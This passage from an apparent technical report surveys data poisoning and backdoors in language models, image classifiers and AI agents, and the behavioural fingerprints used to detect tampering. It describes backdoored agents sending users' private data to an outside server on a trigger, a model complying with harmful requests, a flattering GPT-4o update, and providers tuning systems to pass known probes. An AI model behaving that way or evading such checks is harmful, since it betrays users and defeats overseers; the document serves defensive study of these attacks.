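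The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

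Surprisingly, adding more clean text doesn't dilute the effect of each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues suggest two reasons. Larger models learn more from each example, and a model may need a certain number of updates that include poison, however many clean updates come in between. They present the second reason as a hypothesis, supported by their finding that each poisoned sample was less effective when many were packed into the same batches.

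The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to the hospital's situation. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German in more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The contractor in case C could therefore do harm with so few false summaries that they would be easy to overlook in a large delivery. However, producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated ones need more data.

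The closest examination of ordinary behaviour came from further experiments with Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. These experiments resumed its training partway through and taught it to switch to German at the trigger. Clean accuracy, here the share of untriggered prompts on which the model stayed in English, did not fall. One backdoored Pythia model scored within a percentage point of the clean one on each of eight standard tests of language and reasoning.

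Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that resembled the trigger, and the poisoned Pythia models sometimes switched language for those too. This mostly disappeared after more training on clean text, so poison from early in a training run would be harder to find than poison from the end. The backdoor in the fine-tuned Llama model described above was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger, and behaved properly on every clean prompt and on 93% of prompts with a phrase resembling the trigger. The failures on the other 7% are evidence of the backdoor, but a tester would need a phrase that resembles the trigger to see them.

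An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools or a web browser, gives a tester more behaviour to examine. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on recordings of completed tasks, some of which they had poisoned. The poisoned recordings were meant to make an agent send the user's private information to an outside server when it met the trigger. In a simulated shop, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with 100 poisoned recordings among about 4,000, about 1% of the time with 80, and never with 40.

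The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean recordings, though the test could have missed a slight loss of ability. It had 115 shop tasks, repeated three times, and the reported uncertainty was around 2.6 percentage points either way. Fine-tuning on the poisoned recordings still made the agents much better at the tasks. In one experiment, task success rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a customer who compared the finished agent with the model before fine-tuning would have seen an improvement. The attacker in that experiment had only planted instructions in a software tool's output. Another AI agent followed them while making the recordings, and the new agent learned from its example.

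Boisvert and colleagues found one case where a backdoor affected ordinary work. A trigger made of random-looking characters was much harder to learn than one made of natural words. They had to poison a quarter of the web-browsing data for the attack to succeed 59% of the time. At that level, the agent completed only 11.4% of its tasks, compared with 21.6% at a lower poisoning rate. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger that reads like normal text.

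### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pre-training, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This post-training might remove a backdoor before anyone installs the model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their 250 documents would still affect the model after realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

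They did run a simplified version, in which they fine-tuned models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. This was meant to resemble safety training, with German output standing in for harmful output. The Pythia model's attack success rate fell almost to zero, and 100 examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's below 30%. But this training directly targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not know. In case C, nobody would think to train the model specifically against leaving out allergies when an odd phrase appears.

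Further pre-training on general clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

Boisvert and colleagues' agents kept their backdoors much better. After more fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the tool-use tasks and every time in web browsing. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a reward for completing tasks. Over three rounds, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks contained no trigger, so the agent never displayed the bad behaviour, and the reward would not have penalised it anyway if the agent finished the task.

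These results don't show what would happen to a backdoor planted during pre-training. Boisvert and colleagues planted theirs during fine-tuning, and in the test that added further clean fine-tuning, they had poisoned a quarter to a half of the original fine-tuning data. A backdoor may be more fragile when poisoned data makes up only 0.00016% of a model's training data. The evidence does suggest that better performance on ordinary tasks isn't a sign that a backdoor has weakened, because an agent can become noticeably better at its work without losing any of its backdoor.

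### Backdoors that wait for the customer

Yang and colleagues designed a backdoor for image classifiers that stays dormant until a customer adapts the downloaded model to their own task. The customer adapts it through visual prompt learning, a method that needs little compute. They leave the model's weights unchanged and instead train a border of pixels to put around every picture. With the border in place, the model's old categories can stand for new ones.

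The attacker is the company that supplies the model. It guesses the task the customer will want to do, learns its own border for it, and trains the model to misclassify pictures that have both the border and a trigger, in this case a small white square. It also trains on clean pictures so the model stays useful. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as model poisoning. The results below are for ResNet50, a common image classifier, adapted to sort pictures into ten everyday categories.

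| Measurement | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures assigned to the attacker's category, after adaptation | 12.44% | 98.66% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, before adaptation | 76.15% | 72.03% |
| Accuracy on the new task without a trigger, after adaptation | 51.58% | 91.04% |

Before adaptation, the backdoored models assigned 0.10% of triggered ImageNet pictures to the attacker's category, the same as clean ones. This is about the rate expected by chance with 1,000 equally common categories. Even a customer who knew the trigger would not have found the backdoor by trying the trigger on the downloaded model.

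The poisoned model also lost about four percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes it as keeping its accuracy on the original task. The test has 50,000 pictures, so the drop is far larger than sampling error. Comparing the model with a trusted copy of the original would clearly reveal the drop but would not prove sabotage, because innocent further training can reduce accuracy just as much, as the experiment with the capitals showed. Yang and colleagues also report identical error rates for clean and backdoored models on triggered ImageNet pictures, which is hard to reconcile with a four-point gap on clean ones.

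The larger trace was an improvement of almost 40 points on the customer's task, which occurred because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar pictures. This would probably please a customer. The improvement also depends on the attacker's choice of data. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack on a smaller classifier with pictures from a different collection, the backdoored model's accuracy on the new task was 54.16%, against 54.10% for the clean model, and the attack still worked 97.64% of the time.

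Help Net Security reports no record of this attack in deployed systems. The experiments covered only image classifiers and one way of adapting them, and it is unclear how well the idea carries over to language models. But the experiments show that a clean result from a downloaded model may not apply to the system a customer builds from it, so the tests have to be repeated after the adaptation.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes another attack that needs two conditions at once. The attacker changes a configuration file and the program that passes text to and from the model, but leaves the weights alone and, despite the attack's name, does not poison the training data. A manifest of every file, signed by the original publisher, would reveal the change.

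The table shows what each kind of data poisoning looks like when no trigger is present and what a fixed set of probes would need in order to expose it.

| Kind of poisoning | Trace on ordinary inputs | What a fixed test would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Lower scores on many subjects, which ordinary training can also cause | Questions on a wide range of subjects, with results from a clean model that had similar training |
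| Shift across many answers | More harmful or slanted answers, or changed preferences, often with normal exam scores | Open-ended questions on many subjects, with a check on the content of the answers |
| Errors on one topic or class | Wrong answers on that topic, with little or no change in the overall score | Several probes on the affected topic, scored separately, including tasks that depend on the fact |
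| Backdoor with a trigger | Usually none, but sometimes misbehaviour on inputs that resemble the trigger | The trigger or something close to it |
| Backdoor dormant until adaptation | Perhaps a small loss on the original task or a surprising gain on the new one | The trigger, used on the model after adaptation |

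## What a behavioural fingerprint records and when a deviation counts

Even with the right questions, a tester needs a rule for deciding when a different answer matters. Language models often answer the same question differently, and legitimate updates can also change their answers, so a rule that counted every difference would raise constant false alarms. But a very tolerant rule would pass a poisoned model.

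### The parts of a fingerprint

A behavioural fingerprint has five parts:

- a set of probes x₁, …, xₙ and the conditions for running them, such as the sampling settings and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question)
- a measurement m of the model's response to each probe
- a baseline, which is the stored set of measurements from the reference model M₀
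- a distance D between new measurements and the baseline
- a threshold τ

If F(M) stands for all the measurements on model M, the tester flags M when

D(F(M), F(M₀)) > τ

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint with all five parts, designed to check whether companies that resell access to language models provide the models they advertise. One probe asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical. The stored answer is 126°C, and a new answer matches if it is within 3°C. The fingerprint uses only obscure questions that the reference model answered consistently, including some it consistently got wrong, because the test measures agreement with the stored answers rather than accuracy. The distance is the share of valid answers that no longer match.

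They set the threshold by measuring how often a model's answers change when the same probes are repeated. When they put 681 stored probes to Claude Opus 4.6 again, 4.3% of the answers failed to match. To allow for chance, they took a 99% upper confidence bound on that rate. They flag a suspect model only if its number of mismatches would have less than a 5% chance of occurring even at the higher rate. A rough calculation from their figures puts the bound at about 6.4% and the flagging threshold at about 8%, so the mismatch rate has to nearly double before they flag a model. This margin protects honest resellers from false alarms. None occurred in 44 repeat tests on genuine models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

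### What to record

The simplest measurement is a total score. It takes little storage and is fairly stable, but it doesn't show which answers changed. Two models can both score 95% and fail on entirely different questions.

Storing the exact answers keeps that detail but also makes the record sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with the weights. In *TRAP* (2024), Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues asked several models for a random string of four digits and collected 10,000 answers. Three of the models always answered "1234", so this answer could not distinguish them. Another model, Guanaco-7B, gave different answers when the researchers changed the system prompt.

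A tester can also record how often a model gives each possible answer. This would catch poisoning that has nearly changed an answer. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, for example, some true capitals were still more probable than the false ones after poisoning, but their lead had almost vanished. If the operator doesn't expose the model's probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Bruckner (2026) did this in *One Token Is Enough* with ten one-word tasks, such as naming a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. Models' answers to such questions aren't very random, and the pattern differs between models. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

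Bruckner compares two sets of answers by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

Here p and q give the share of each answer from the two models, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. Suppose a model used to answer 42 every time and now answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. The old distribution has entropy 0, the new one has entropy 1, and the average of the two distributions has entropy 0.81, so the divergence is 0.81 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.31. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all the tasks and languages.

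Refusal rates are also easy to record, but Bruckner leaves them out of the fingerprint so that a new safety filter won't make the same model look like a different one. Someone checking for tampering would want to include them, because a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests is a concern whatever the cause. It makes sense to store them separately from the other answers, since a change in the filter could then explain a change in refusals without casting doubt on those answers.

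For an AI agent, the record can include decision traces, meaning the steps the agent took, the tools it used and the information it sent them. Two correct runs may take different routes, so comparing whole traces word for word would produce many false alarms. Comparing particular features, such as which outside servers the agent contacted, is more practical. This comparison could expose an agent that leaks private data, like those that Boisvert and colleagues trained, but only on a run that contained the trigger.

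### Ownership, identity and integrity

Researchers use the word "fingerprint" for tools with quite different purposes, and a good tool for one can be useless for another.

An *ownership fingerprint* helps a developer prove that somebody has copied its model. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) train a model to give set replies to ten secret questions. They select each reply from 256 candidates by hashing the question together with the whole list of questions, so an owner can't easily choose questions and replies afterwards to fit a model. The owner puts the ten questions to the suspected copy, and two correct replies are enough to establish ownership.

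The pass mark is low because a thief might fine-tune the stolen model or quantize it (store its weights at lower precision) to remove the evidence. If such changes cut the chance of each correct reply from 90% to 30%, the owner would still get at least two correct replies 85% of the time, assuming the replies are independent. A passing result is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has altered the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 such pairs in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They also count survival after fine-tuning as a mark of quality.

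These planted replies also differ from malicious backdoors only in purpose. Russinovich and colleagues describe their fingerprint as a benign form of backdoor. A tester who finds a hidden response in a model may therefore have found the developer's proof of ownership.

An *identity fingerprint* distinguishes one model from another, which is what Bruckner and Fang's group both set out to do. Bruckner tested 165 models. Two halves of the same model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and answers from different models by 0.46. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. Fang and colleagues did better on a smaller set of 16 models. Their test caught all 155 substitutions that could plausibly save a reseller money or trouble.

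An *integrity fingerprint* has to detect small changes in a model whose identity nobody disputes. The hospital's poisoned model in case B is a fine-tuned version of the model named in its record, and an identity test could correctly confirm this. Fang and colleagues' work on quantization shows how much the two aims differ. They compared nine alternative deployments of two models with the reference versions. Several of the deployments were quantized, but their usual test flagged none of the nine. This was a success for an identity test, since each deployment was still nominally the same model as its reference.

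They then compared the answers probe by probe using McNemar's test, which considers only the probes where one version matched the stored answer and the other didn't. The test separated four of the nine deployments from their references. One of the four had a p-value of 0.035, which is weak evidence across nine comparisons, but another had a p-value of 0.00006. The stored answers therefore contained evidence of a change that the overall mismatch rate did not show. How well such comparisons detect deliberate tampering has to be tested separately.

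Greater sensitivity brings more false alarms if the tester doesn't hold the conditions fixed. Fang and colleagues also ran several rival tests on models with varying system prompts, temperatures (which control how random the answers are) and retrieved documents. One rival, which compares whole distributions of generated text, detected all 60 substitutions but also rejected the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. Although Fang and colleagues developed a competing test, their comparison illustrates why the definition of a fingerprint should include the conditions. A new system prompt could well change the hospital's summaries, and the hospital might want to know about it, but the change would not be evidence of poisoned training data.

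### The ABCD framework

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine provenance and behaviour in a single scheme for identifying AI agents. They call it the ABCD framework, after its four layers:

- A, the algorithmic fingerprint, records the hash of the weights, the version and the configuration, which makes it a provenance record.
- B, the behavioural fingerprint, records what the agent does over a period of time.
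- C, the cryptographic identity, gives each agent its own key for signing.
- D, delegation, links the agent to a human owner and limits what it may do on the owner's behalf.

They define the behavioural fingerprint as a function Φ_Beh(agent, W), which returns attributes and their values over an observation window W. The attributes can include the refusal rate, a benchmark score, decision traces and the 95th percentile of latency (the response time that 95% of requests stay within). A "coherence policy" then compares these values with the agent's declared specification and baseline.

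Their Theorem 1 concerns an adversary who replaces the registered weights w* with different weights w′ while the agent is in service. It states that the policy will detect the replacement if, for at least one monitored attribute a,

|Φ_Beh(agent, W)[a] − baseline[a]| > τₐ

where τₐ is the tolerance for that attribute. Corollary 2 gives the other side. The adversary escapes this check if and only if every monitored attribute stays within its tolerance, across all the inputs the agent meets during the window.

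For example, a hypothetical trading agent has a baseline latency of 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The platform sets the tolerance at three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A reading of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert to the owner because it is 80 above the baseline. A deviation of 30 milliseconds would be within the tolerance and would not trigger an alert.

The theorem nearly restates the policy. The policy raises an alarm when an attribute goes out of bounds, and the theorem applies only to replacements that push an attribute out of bounds. Ramil and colleagues reply that the theorem is conditional, not circular, just as proofs about digital signatures rest on assumptions. But cryptographers have spent decades attacking the assumptions behind signatures. A user of this framework needs to know whether a malicious change will show up in a monitored attribute.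 Ramil and colleagues concede that this is still an open empirical question for real attacks, and they report no experiments on it.

Monitoring more attributes is one way that can leave an adversary less room, but each added attribute also brings false alarms. If readings follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks on one attribute. With 20 independent attributes, the chance of at least one false alarm per check rises to about 5%.

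Their other suggestion is to use better statistical rules, such as the CUSUM chart from industrial quality control. This keeps a running total of how far each reading exceeds the baseline, so that small deviations accumulate:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (reading − baseline)/σ − k)

Here σ is the standard deviation and k is a small allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. With the common choice of k = 0.5 and an alarm when S exceeds 5, a steady delay of 30 milliseconds adds 1.5 at each reading and triggers the alarm at the fourth. The chart makes a small, lasting change easier to notice, but it can't identify the cause. A busy network could also produce this delay.

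Even a perfect version of this check would miss the poisoning in cases B and C, because the theorem covers only the replacement of registered weights with other weights. In both cases, the company registered weights that were already poisoned and took its baseline from them, so the expected deviation on every attribute is zero.

The theorem does fit case A, where somebody swaps the weights after signing. Ramil and colleagues rely on behaviour there because outsiders cannot see a deployed agent's weights to hash them again. The hospital has the files, so it can hash them itself.

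### How many probes a small change needs

Suppose the hospital does have a clean version for comparison and a test of 1,000 questions, of which the clean model answers 95% correctly. Ten of the questions, or 1%, are about drug interactions. Poisoning raises the error rate on that topic from 5% to 25% and changes nothing else. The expected fall in the total score is

0.01 × (25% − 5%) = 0.2 percentage points

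while the standard error of the score, which is how much it would typically vary from one random set of 1,000 such questions to another, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The model makes five times as many mistakes on a dangerous topic, but its total score changes by less than a third of the standard error. Averaging hid the misread trucks in Dahme's vehicle classifier in the same way.

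Scoring the drug-interaction questions separately helps, but ten questions are too few. The clean model would get 0.5 of them wrong on average and the poisoned one 2.5. A rule that flagged three or more errors would catch the poisoned model only 47% of the time and falsely flag the clean one about 1% of the time. With 100 questions on drug interactions, the models would average 5 and 25 errors. A rule that flagged 13 or more would then miss the poisoned model well under 1% of the time, and would falsely flag the clean one just as rarely. If an attack is confined to one topic and somebody has guessed which, 90 more questions on that topic help more than thousands on others.

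Small changes spread over all the answers are more expensive to detect. Suppose the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it puts separate sets of questions to the clean and suspect versions, the number of answers it needs from each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

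The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a change of half a percentage point instead of one would take roughly four times as many answers. The answers must also be independent, so asking 80 questions about a hundred times each would not be enough. Repetition shows how consistently a model answers those 80 questions, which may not be typical of the rest.

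Putting the same questions to both versions can reduce the number a great deal. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate sets, one version may happen to get more of the hard ones. With shared questions this source of variation cancels out, and only the questions where one version is right and the other wrong carry information. Let b be the share that only the clean version gets right, and c the share that only the suspect version gets right. The change in the error rate is b − c, and the number of shared questions needed is roughly

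n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If b is 1.5% and c is 0.5%, the change is still one percentage point, but about 1,570 questions are enough.

The saving depends on the two versions agreeing on most questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, b + c would be about 10.4% and the hospital would again need more than 8,000 questions. Random variation in the answers moves b + c towards that figure. Fang and colleagues found that models disagreed with their own stored answers on 1.3% to 16.2% of probes, even though the researchers had chosen the probes for stability. Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of this noise but requires more queries.

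### Ordinary noise in hosted models

Much of the variation comes from sampling. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so a repeated question can get a new answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the program choose the most probable word every time, which reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition, which differs between chips and with how the server groups its requests. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

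Bruckner measured the effect with one-word answers at temperature zero. Three repetitions of a question gave the same answer in 90.4% of cases when a single provider ran the model, and in 84.5% when the answers came from a mixture of providers. At normal temperature, answers from the same model on two providers' servers typically differed by 0.23 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, compared with 0.14 for two halves of one model's answers. Of the 34 pairs of providers running the same model, 10 differed more than some pairs of different models did. The providers may have quantized or updated the model, and Bruckner does not accuse them of fraud.

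Providers also change their systems while keeping the model's public name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They sent the same prompt each time, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, and recorded the code OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. If each name stood for one unchanging system, each should have returned only one code.

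| Model | Date in the name | Different codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | none | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 223 | 7.2% |

Four of the names include a date and are supposed to refer to a fixed version, yet even the most stable of them returned 37 codes. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, and a new code might reflect different hardware with the same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that this much variation would defeat fingerprints that treat a model's output as a direct proxy for the model. That goes further than their evidence, because they counted codes but didn't measure how much the answers changed. They do establish that a tester can't assume a hosted model has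 stayed the same just because its name has.

Some updates change a model's behaviour enough for users to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. A fingerprint with probes for flattery could have correctly detected the change in behaviour, even though nobody had poisoned the model.

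A baseline can also go out of date through slow drift. When Fang and colleagues repeated their tests over several months, all 16 models still matched their baselines after seven weeks, and 10 of the 11 they retested after about six months still did. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. These tests were run on the reference services, so a tester who kept using the old baseline would have raised false alarms about honest resellers of GLM-5. A tester who still has access to a trusted reference can avoid this by probing it at the same time as the suspect model.

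A provider that wanted to hide a change could also adjust the new system to give the old answers to known probes. Ristea and Mavroudis propose keeping some probes public so that anyone can repeat the check, keeping others private, and replacing probes regularly. If the private probes show a change and the public ones don't, the provider may have tuned the system to pass. The private probes would have to resemble ordinary traffic, or the provider could recognise them too.

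The hospital can avoid most of this noise because it runs the model on its own servers, where it can keep the hardware, software and sampling settings constant. The fingerprint is most useful when the company sends a new version. The hash will then differ for a legitimate reason, and the hospital has to judge whether it should expect the changes in behaviour.

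## Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version

Behavioural fingerprints work best when the tester has a version of the model they know is clean. They can design the probes on the clean version and compare its answers with those of the suspect version. This is especially useful against backdoors. A backdoor usually has no visible effect on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, but an attacker has to change some weights to plant one, and the model uses many of the same weights for everything else. The model's answer to a well-chosen probe can therefore change even if the probe doesn't contain the trigger.

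### Probes that react to small changes in the weights

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed an early method of this kind for image classifiers, called Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting. In its scenario, a customer uploads a model to a cloud service and keeps a copy. The customer can't rely on a hash, because a dishonest provider could report the original model's hash while running a different model. The customer can only send images and look at the answers.

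Suppose somebody changes the weights W by a small amount Δw. The model's output f for a picture x then changes by roughly

f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) · Δw

The customer doesn't know Δw but can choose x. He and colleagues start with an ordinary photograph and adjust its pixels to increase

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

which measures how strongly the output depends on the weights. They stop before the picture looks unnatural, so that the provider can't easily recognise it as a test. Computing S requires the weights of the clean copy, but the test itself needs only black-box access to the suspect model.

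A single picture may miss some changes to the model. If a neuron (one unit of the network) outputs zero for that picture, small changes to the weights that carry its output don't affect the answer, so He and colleagues choose a set of pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible.

They flagged the suspect model if it labelled any probe differently from the trusted version. With two probes, they detected a backdoor in a face-recognition network 99.8% of the time. They also tested a traffic-sign classifier that an attacker had poisoned to misread stop signs. Two sensitive probes detected the change almost every time, compared with 10.6% of the time for two ordinary pictures. Compression was harder to detect. When they stored a network's weights with 8 bits each instead of 32, one probe detected the change half the time, and ten probes detected it 99.96% of the time.

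These percentages are averages over 10,000 random selections of probes, apparently with a single tampered network for each kind of attack. Nearly any selection of the probes would therefore have caught these particular attacks, but the method may not catch 99.8% of backdoors in general. The classifiers tested always gave the same answer to the same picture, so He and colleagues report no false alarms.

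Later methods place the probes near a decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another. A slight change in the weights can move the boundary past a probe and change its label. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) places probes where the boundary is steep, which makes the output especially sensitive to tampering, and spreads them along the boundary so that they don't all test the same part. The paper reports better detection with less computation than earlier methods that use only the label.

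Such probes are a poor choice for a language model. Near a boundary, two words are almost equally likely, so sampling alone will often switch the answer. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, look for prompts whose answers are stable in the original model but would become less stable if the weights moved. They search for a prompt x that maximises

J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

Here H is the entropy of the first token of the answer, ∇H measures how fast H changes with each weight, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A low H means that the original model gives nearly the same first token every time. A large ‖∇H‖ means that a small change in the weights could make other tokens noticeably more likely. Directly maximising the difference between the original and tampered models' answers would be better, but that requires knowing in advance how the weights will change. The entropy gradient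 is a substitute that takes little compute.

The test sends each probe to the suspect model up to 100 times. It raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears too early, or if the proportions of the recorded tokens no longer fit. Changing the temperature also changes these proportions, but predictably, because it raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results. The test estimates that power from the answers and raises no alarm for changes in the proportions that temperature explains.

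Hu and colleagues tried the method on five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the poisoning tests, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned. A single probe detected the change in 76% to 89% of trials when the training adjusted all the weights, but in only 35% to 55% when they used LoRA, which saves computation by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Five probes detected it in at least 96% of trials in every case. After only ten training steps on poisoned data, one probe detected the change in 38% of trials and five probes detected it in 98.8%.

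False alarms occurred in 0.2% to 1.5% of trials with one probe and at most 0.54% with five. If any one of the five probes could raise the alarm, adding probes would have increased the rate, so Hu and colleagues must have combined the evidence in some stricter way. The measured rates are better evidence than their formula for the risk of false alarms, which is too optimistic. According to the formula, the chance that a clean model gives an unexpected first token is at most the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Suppose a model answers a probe with one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.33 nats, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the formula puts the chance of the less common answer at no more than 2.7%, when it is actually 10%.

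The probes are also easy to recognise. A typical one is a string of 20 tokens with a perplexity of about 5,700, compared with 22 for natural text of the same length. A dishonest provider could detect such strings and answer them with the original model. Hiding pieces of the probe in ordinary text reduced the perplexity to 32. The hospital runs its own server, so it wouldn't need to hide the probes, but it would still have to generate them. Generating 100 probes for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two high-end graphics processors.

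### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Other tests use ordinary prompts and compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from a reference model P and a hosted service Q, then calculate

MMD = k(P, P) + k(Q, Q) − 2k(P, Q)

MMD stands for Maximum Mean Discrepancy. In their preferred version, k is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the service, but an answer from the reference and one from the service agree at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the models were identical, it would be about zero.

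With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that somebody had quantized a model or watermarked its output. It was worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the prompts were Wikipedia passages. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial deployments of Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of those.

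*DiFR* (2025) describes a related method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service. The tester ranks that answer against typically 100 answers from a reference model run on their own computer. If the two models are identical, every rank is equally likely.

A service that reveals token probabilities allows a much cheaper test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times at two different dates and calculate

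S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers need a way to judge whether S is unusually large. They repeatedly split all the replies into two random groups and recalculate S. If random splits rarely give such a large value, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

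| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues didn't test backdoors, but an attacker who controlled the training could choose LoRA because it is harder to detect.

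They also tracked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. Testing this often requires a very low false alarm rate, so they reported a change only when S was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. None of the 37 were at OpenAI, whose models they had tracked for a combined 6.9 years. Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded dozens of configuration codes for each OpenAI model name they checked. This contrast supports the suspicion that many new codes don't mark a noticeable change in behaviour, although the periods differ and the threshold would hide small changes.

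### From "changed" to "poisoned"

All of these tests check whether a model has changed, but legitimate updates change it too. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish malicious changes from benign updates, so the customer needs new probes after every update. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models on both clean and poisoned data, and their results show how serious this problem is. The table gives the average detection rate with one probe.

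| Fine-tuning method | Clean data | Data with 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Last three layers only | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| LoRA | 42.1% | 42.0% |

The test detects fine-tuning, and poisoning makes almost no difference to the result. Suppose the hospital thinks one update in 1,000 is poisoned, which is odds of 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by 82.9/80.8, or about 1.03, so the hospital learns almost nothing about whether this update is poisoned. The alarm is useful only when nobody should have changed the model.

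To find out whether an update is poisoned, the hospital needs a comparison that isolates the suspect data. Suppose the company's first release was clean and it added the contractor's summaries for the second. The company could retrain the second release, replacing those summaries with the same number from a supplier it trusts. The two versions of the second release would then have similar training, so most of the effects of an ordinary update would cancel out in the comparison. Tian and Rizoiu used this design in their experiment with capitals.

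The company also has to know how much the result varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which can change the order of the examples, for instance. If this variation has standard deviation σ and the company trains each version k times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ × √(2/k)

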